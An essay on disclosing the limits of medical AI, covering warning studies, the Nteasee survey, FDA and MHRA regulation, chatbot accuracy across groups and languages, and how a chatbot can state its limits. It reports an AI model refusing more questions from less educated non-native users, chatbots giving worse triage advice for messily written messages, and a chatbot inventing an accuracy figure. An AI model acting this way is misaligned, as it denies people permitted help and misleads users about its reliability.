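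Making clinicians more sceptical in general doesn't seem to help much. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists. One study varied how much explanation came with each suggestion, and a second primed the radiologists to feel positive, negative, ambivalent or neutral about AI. The radiologists tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions in all these conditions. This is discouraging for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is meant to keep the people overseeing a system aware of automation bias.

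Showing clinicians how a program reached its answer has also done little to protect them from its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others with predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example toward diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

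Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with the highlighted image. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the image, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlighting often fell on areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, but clinicians had to notice this and infer the bias themselves. A plain statement that the model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80 would have been easier to use, though the experiment didn't test one.

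Showing a probability may not be a good way to communicate that a particular result is uncertain. Nikhil Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with 180 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI's probabilities were more accurate than the predictions of most of the radiologists, yet seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists did better when its predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain. A probability near 50% should have left them to rely on their own reading, but it seems to have led some of them to change a correct one. When a program can't give a useful answer, it may be safer to withhold the number and state plainly that there is no result.

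Specific descriptions of where a system fails look more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave 225 people three tasks, such as spotting fake reviews and identifying birds, and told some of them which kinds of cases the AI tended to get wrong. These descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people catch the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was strong. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to telling users that a system works less well for a particular group. But the participants weren't clinicians, and their answers didn't affect any patients.

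The form of the output can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups became more likely to send the police to Black or Muslim people. When the same AI flagged a risk of violence but recommended no action, their decisions showed no such bias. Participants received no warning about the AI in either case, so the change in wording prevented the bias without a label.

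A warning that appears too often also loses its effect. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of studies, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. If a hospital where most patients have dark skin attached the same caution to every result from those patients, doctors would soon stop noticing it. A hospital can better account for a limit that affects most of its patients when it decides whether to buy the system or where to set its threshold.

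### The Nteasee study

Many African clinicians already use software that companies have developed and tested elsewhere. *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by Google researchers, interviewed 50 experts on health and AI, most of them living in African countries, and surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Before the interviews, the clinicians among the experts considered a foreign diagnostic tool with three known limits: it needed patients' past health records to perform at its best, its developers had used images from a different device, and it performed worse for African Americans.

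Nine clinicians said the result for African Americans would affect their decision most, because most of them considered their own patients genetically and demographically similar to that group. Four said the need for past records would matter most, since many clinics still keep them on paper. The clinicians worried least about the different device, because they expected algorithms to work despite the difference. Most would still have used the tool, but cautiously, by evaluating it for their own needs or limiting it to more general purposes. A doctor in Ghana would have used it only for routine cases in which a wrong diagnosis would do less harm.

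The clinicians' caution was sensible, but the scenario shows how easily people can take a warning that a tool works less well for one group as a prediction about another. Nobody had tested the tool on patients in Ghana or Kenya. It might well do worse there too if it did worse in African Americans because of skin colour, but it might not if the cause was unequal access to care in US hospitals. To judge this, the clinicians would have needed to know why the tool did worse, and by how much.

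They may also have worried too little about the equipment. The UK breast screening study found that a newer scanner greatly raised the program's recall rate, but found no notable disadvantage by ethnicity. A message about race attracts attention because people understand it immediately, whereas a message about a scanner may need to state the consequence, for example that the clinic should expect nearly twice as many recalls until it resets the threshold.

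In the public survey, 33% of people said they would use an AI tool that had been less accurate for a group of people, 31% said they wouldn't, and 35% said it would depend. About three quarters had said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI, so unequal accuracy seems to matter to many people who otherwise trust the technology.

The 35% who said it would depend probably gave the best answer, because the question didn't specify which group was affected, how large the difference was or what care people would get instead. The sample was also unusual, since everyone had finished high school, read complex English very well and knew something about AI, and 57% were under 30. People in a clinic with no doctor may also act differently from how they say they would in a survey.

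### What patients do with a warning

Patients can use a "not tested" message if it explains why the missing evidence matters. In *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public*, a randomised trial with 2,944 US adults, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) asked participants to make a hypothetical choice between a newly approved heartburn drug and an older one with a longer safety record. Of those who received no explanation, 34% chose the older drug, compared with 53% of those who read that the serious side effects of new drugs may emerge only after approval. Adding direct advice to ask for a drug with a longer record made no further difference.

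The trial is good evidence that ordinary people can act on a gap in the evidence without a doctor telling them what to choose. However, a screening program differs from a heartburn drug, and these patients had an equally easy alternative.

General reassurance about bias seems to have less effect than information about accuracy. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 Americans to choose between an AI clinic and a human specialist in an imagined case. Hearing that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%, while hearing that it avoided racial or financial bias made no significant difference. The experiment tested reassurances, not warnings, so it doesn't show how patients would react to bad news. But it suggests that a patient would find "it misses about one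 case in five in people with dark skin" more useful than "it may be biased".

### When disclosure protects people and when it shifts responsibility

A warning can leave patients worse off if those who decline the tool don't get other care. Take the degraded tool from the earlier example, with a net benefit of 20.5 per 1,000 people screened. Suppose the clinic warns everyone that the tool works less well for them, and refers the 31% who decline it (the share who said no in the Nteasee survey) to a specialist. If only 22% of them attend, as in the control group of the ACCESS trial, the total net benefit falls to about 16.7. If all of them attend, it rises to about 25.8. The break-even attendance rate is again 54%.

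Patients have a right to know about a material weakness in a test, even if some of them then make a choice that turns out badly. Because of that risk, the clinic should spend as much effort on the alternative to the test as on the wording of the warning. A same-day appointment, or a specialist who reviews the photograph remotely, would help patients more than a better leaflet.

Disclosure protects people best when the reader can tell that it applies, has a better option and still has time to choose it. A hospital committee comparing two skin devices can reject the one with no data on dark skin. A doctor who knows that positive results in teenagers are usually false can wait for an eye examination before frightening a family. A nurse in a clinic with one device and no doctor can do little with the same information, and may be blamed if something goes wrong.

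Companies have a legal reason to give warnings even when nobody can act on them. In most US states, the maker of a prescription device generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. A long list of every group missing from the trial might therefore reduce the company's liability without changing anyone's care. The problem is especially clear with IDx-DR, because no doctor reads the images. Telling the clinic to "use clinical judgement" about the result would make its staff responsible for a judgement the program was designed to make without them.

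Regulators could make such warnings harder to misuse by requiring companies to specify the error, its likely size and a practical response in each one. If the only adequate response is to send every patient in the group to a doctor, the company should state in the indications for use that the system isn't suitable for that group. If the size of the error is unknown, the warning should include a plan to measure it, since otherwise "not tested" can stay on the label for as long as the product is on sale.

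Hospitals also need information that a new product's label cannot contain. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%, which means they approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. A hospital that keeps a similar record of when its staff overrule a diagnostic system, broken down by patient group, can find out whether a warning is changing decisions. It still has to follow up the patients to learn whether those decisions are right.

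## What changes when the system is a general-purpose chatbot?

IDx-DR has one task and a label, so its maker can say which patients the trial excluded. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other general-purpose chatbots will answer almost any medical question from almost anyone. OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data*.

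### Universal deployment without a patient population

Releasing a chatbot that gives medical advice is a form of universal deployment, even if the company doesn't think of it as a medical product. A parent can ask about a baby's fever, or a pregnant woman about a headache, in any language the model can handle. Because the chatbot has no indications for use, none of these uses is off-label, and nobody has had to decide which groups to test.

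A chatbot's accuracy also depends more on its users than an eye-screening program's does. In the ACCESS trial, clinic staff took the photographs, but with a chatbot, the patient decides which symptoms to mention and how to describe them. Someone who doesn't know that black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding may not mention them, and the chatbot may then give sensible advice about the wrong illness.

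The right advice also depends on which country the user lives in, and the user may not mention it. Suppose a set of symptoms multiplies the odds of having a disease by ten. If one person in 1,000 has the disease locally, someone with those symptoms has about a 1% chance of having it. If one in ten has it, the chance is about 53%.

A person using a chatbot at home often has nobody to catch its mistakes, whereas in the Kenyan clinics a clinical officer examined the patient and could ignore the model's advice.

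One advantage of chatbots is that researchers can test them on written cases instead of having to find patients. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% between two languages takes about 700 questions in each. To cover 30 languages, doctors would have to mark about 20,000 answers, which a large AI company could afford. But written cases usually describe the illness clearly and completely, and real users often don't.

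### What OpenAI's terms and health product restrict

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness data. OpenAI describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* says it is for "personal wellness" and points hospitals and other healthcare organisations to a different product, ChatGPT for Healthcare.

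According to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), the first testers of ChatGPT Health had to be outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where local rules require extra compliance work. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the wider release on 23 July, for US users aged 18 and over.

The limits apply only to the health product, so they resemble selective deployment without restricting who can get medical advice. An adult in London can still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same question. The geographical limit also came from differences in regulation, so it doesn't indicate whether the answers are less accurate for British patients.

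OpenAI's general terms restrict what people build with its models more than what they ask ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, and implying that the AI has professional credentials. A company that builds a skin-advice service on an OpenAI model therefore has to involve a licensed professional, but the rule doesn't stop someone from asking ChatGPT about their own rash.

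The October 2025 wording was broader, barring people from using OpenAI's tools for personalised legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing their health. OpenAI replied that nothing had changed and that ChatGPT would still help people understand health information, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, saw the change mainly as an attempt to limit liability, since the chatbot would keep answering as before.

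### Which tools have to declare a use in the United States?

A US law of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised twice in January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings,
2. work from medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines,
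3. support or make recommendations to a health professional, and
4. let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyses photographs. A chatbot that gives medical recommendations to patients fails the third condition, and under the guidance, software that supports or advises patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

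In practice, that sentence hasn't covered ChatGPT, though it seems to. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, and a company that disclaims diagnosis and treatment can argue that its chatbot isn't intended for medical use. Under separate policies, the FDA also leaves many low-risk wellness products alone. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision set no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. Under the federal rule on intended use, the company's knowledge that millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health wouldn't be enough to make it a device. Advertising a product that interprets their medical records strengthens the case that the product is a device.

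To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers of a tool for doctors name its intended patients, describe the data behind it, and identify groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It remains a device partly because doctors can't see details such as those patients' ethnicity and breast density, and so can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Developers can therefore avoid regulation of a tool for doctors by being open about its limits, but oddly they can also avoid regulation of a public chatbot by saying that it isn't for medical use.

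In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It suggested assessing their competence somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which products count as devices, and that formal guidance could take years. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI. Student fellows at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argue that leaving ChatGPT Health unregulated is already causing harm.

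The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. A chatbot company could do some of this monitoring by counting refusals and urgent referrals across millions of conversations. But it rarely learns what was wrong with the patient, so it would still need follow-up studies to find missed diagnoses.

### How accurate are chatbots, and for whom?

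Recent chatbots do well on medical questions written by experts, but they still make dangerous mistakes. Esmaeilzadeh (2025), in *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025. Each model answered five written cases using six styles of instruction. Six clinicians judged the 90 answers and found critical safety problems in 11 of them (12.2%). Even if we treat the answers as independent, the true rate could be from about 7% to 21%.

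Telling the models to put safety first appeared to reduce these problems from 16.2% to 8.9%. But each style had only 15 answers, and no whole number of answers out of 15 gives either percentage, so these must be percentages of something else. The study also reports that the models underestimated how appropriate treatment was for elderly patients and gave too little consideration to culture in end-of-life cases. It used only five cases, which is enough to raise these concerns but too few to measure them.

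Triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, is a harder test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the early version of ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 answers. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers found no significant differences by race or sex, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

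Chatbots identify medical conditions less reliably when real people use them than when they are tested alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group that chose its own sources. Users left out important details and sometimes missed the right answer when the chatbot gave it.

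The gap of about 60 percentage points between the models and their users is larger than almost any difference between patient groups in this field. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a company can't show that with exam questions.

There is less evidence on language. *Better to Ask in English* (Jin et al., 2023) found that GPT-3.5 answered health questions less accurately and less consistently in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Newer models handle these languages much better, so the gap it measured is out of date. The finding is still a good reason to test each language separately, especially languages with little training text.

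The way people write can also change the advice, even within one language. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain wording. GPT-4 and three other models were then about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage the problem at home. People with limited English or little experience of computers are more likely to write such messages.

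A chatbot may also treat people differently based on what they say about themselves. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short user biographies to questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. These weren't medical questions and the model is old, but a company could easily repeat the test with health questions on each new model.

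### Disclaimers have almost disappeared

Chatbots now give fewer disclaimers that they aren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive generations of models. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for those from 2025. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

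The decline in disclaimers may matter less than it seems. Experiments on warnings suggest that general cautions do little to stop people following bad advice, and a disclaimer applies equally to good and dangerous answers. But models became more persuasive over the same period, so users now get fewer warnings about advice they are more likely to believe.

### The UK workshop on limits and disclaimers

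Participants in the MHRA's February 2026 workshop had little faith in disclaimers either. They included regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives. They discussed only products built on language models, including Nu, a health coach that the company Numan presents as a wellness tool. Numan wanted Nu to explain users' blood test results, and the participants thought that interpreting personal medical data could make Nu a medical device.

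They thought that whether a product is a device should depend on what it does and the risk it creates, not on a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice". They also thought a chatbot that tells a user "You have this disease" was more likely to be a device than one that says "You may have this disease". This boundary is weak because a developer can change the wording without changing the advice, and a frightened user may not notice the difference.

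The built-in limits they preferred could restrict a product to certain kinds of question, withhold diagnoses if it isn't a clinical tool, or send users to a professional when they mention something dangerous. To keep such limits from driving people to general-purpose chatbots, the participants recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources. The workshop report says it does not represent MHRA policy.

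### Should unregulated chatbots stop giving medical advice?

The recommendation would protect companies that validate their products. Testing a symptom checker properly is expensive, and a company has less reason to pay for it if an untested free chatbot will answer the same questions. Rare mistakes also affect many people when a chatbot is so widely used. If one in 1,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each day got dangerous advice, 40,000 people a day would be affected.

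But those people would still have had a medical problem if the chatbot had refused to answer. Some would have called a doctor, while others would have searched the web, asked a relative or done nothing. The trial by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence here on what a ban would change. It found that the chatbots' users did about as well as people relying on their usual sources, which suggests that banning advice from those models would have neither harmed nor protected users much. If newer models help people more, a ban would do more harm.

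A ban would also be hard to define. The participants weren't sure whether "you are anaemic" is a diagnosis if "you have low iron" isn't. They noted that telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day is lifestyle advice for most people, but may be medical advice for a patient taking obesity drugs. Under a literal reading of the ban, a chatbot couldn't tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. If the ban made an exception for emergencies, the chatbot would have to assess every user's symptoms to decide whether the exception applied, which is the kind of judgement the ban was meant to stop.

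Enforcement would be uneven too. Large companies might comply, but people can download some models and run them on their own computers, where no company can monitor the models or fix their faults. A ban could move the most determined users from a fairly good chatbot to a worse one.

Withdrawing all medical advice because it is worse in some languages would be levelling down. A better rule would require large providers to measure accuracy and triage errors in each major language and publish the results. Regulators could then restrict particular uses that do more harm than good, such as deciding whether a baby with a fever needs a doctor. This wouldn't eliminate unfair competition, but it would make providers of free chatbots pay for some of the testing that regulated products already need.

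### What can a chatbot truthfully say about its own limits?

A chatbot often has no information about who the user is. It could infer this from a name or spelling mistakes, but the inference may be wrong, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues give good reason to worry about how a model uses such information. Connected medical records can supply a user's age, medicines and test results, but they don't show how accurate the chatbot is for people like that user.

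The chatbot doesn't automatically have access to its own test results either. If someone asks how reliable it is for Black women over 60, it can generate a plausible percentage with no data behind it. It can give a true figure only if the provider has measured one and given the chatbot access to it. Otherwise, the truthful answer is that it has no figure. This is true for almost every user, so repeating it in every answer would achieve as little as the old disclaimers. The provider should state it once, clearly, and the chatbot should mention a limit only when it affects what the user should do.

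It can often do this from medical knowledge, without any data on its own performance. Suppose someone writes that their home pulse oximeter shows 93% and asks whether that is safe. The chatbot could respond in four ways.

| Response | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't advise on medical readings." | The user may assume that 93% is fine |
| Ask for more | "Are you short of breath? Do you have a lung condition, or dark skin?" | The user may not reply, or may be too ill to wait |
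| Answer with a limit | "That is lower than normal for most people. Oximeters can also read too high on dark skin, so your real level may be lower still." | The user still has to decide what to do |
| Refer | "Contact a doctor today. If you're struggling to breathe, call an ambulance now." | It helps only if the user can get care |

The best reply combines the last three, starting with the emergency advice because it can't wait for the user's answer. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the advice. Here, the user's skin tone matters because it affects the oximeter's readings, but their nationality probably doesn't matter. Asking about pregnancy is useful before suggesting a medicine, but unnecessary when explaining how vaccines work.

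More information about the user doesn't help if the weakness is in the model. For example, a chatbot that has never been tested in Hausa can ask a Hausa speaker sensible questions and still misunderstand the replies. The provider could offer a human interpreter or a local health line, or at least tell the user that nobody has checked the chatbot's medical answers in Hausa.

Referring the user to a doctor is the natural choice when a mistake could be serious, but the user may not go. Most of the patients whom the ACCESS clinics referred to a specialist didn't. A reply that also explains which symptoms need urgent care gives some protection to people who can't get an appointment. Unnecessary referrals also take up doctors' time. If a chatbot with 40 million daily health users caused one unnecessary visit for every 100 of them, doctors would see 400,000 extra patients a day.

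Refusal makes sense for narrow tasks that a chatbot is known to do poorly, or when a wrong answer could be lethal and better help is close by, such as calculating a child's dose of a dangerous drug when a pharmacist is a phone call away. It is much harder to justify as a general response to uncertainty, because the people with the fewest alternatives lose the most. A chatbot that turns away Hausa speakers three times as often as English speakers is selectively deployed, even without a label stating the restriction, so providers should track how often their chatbots refuse or refer people in each language.
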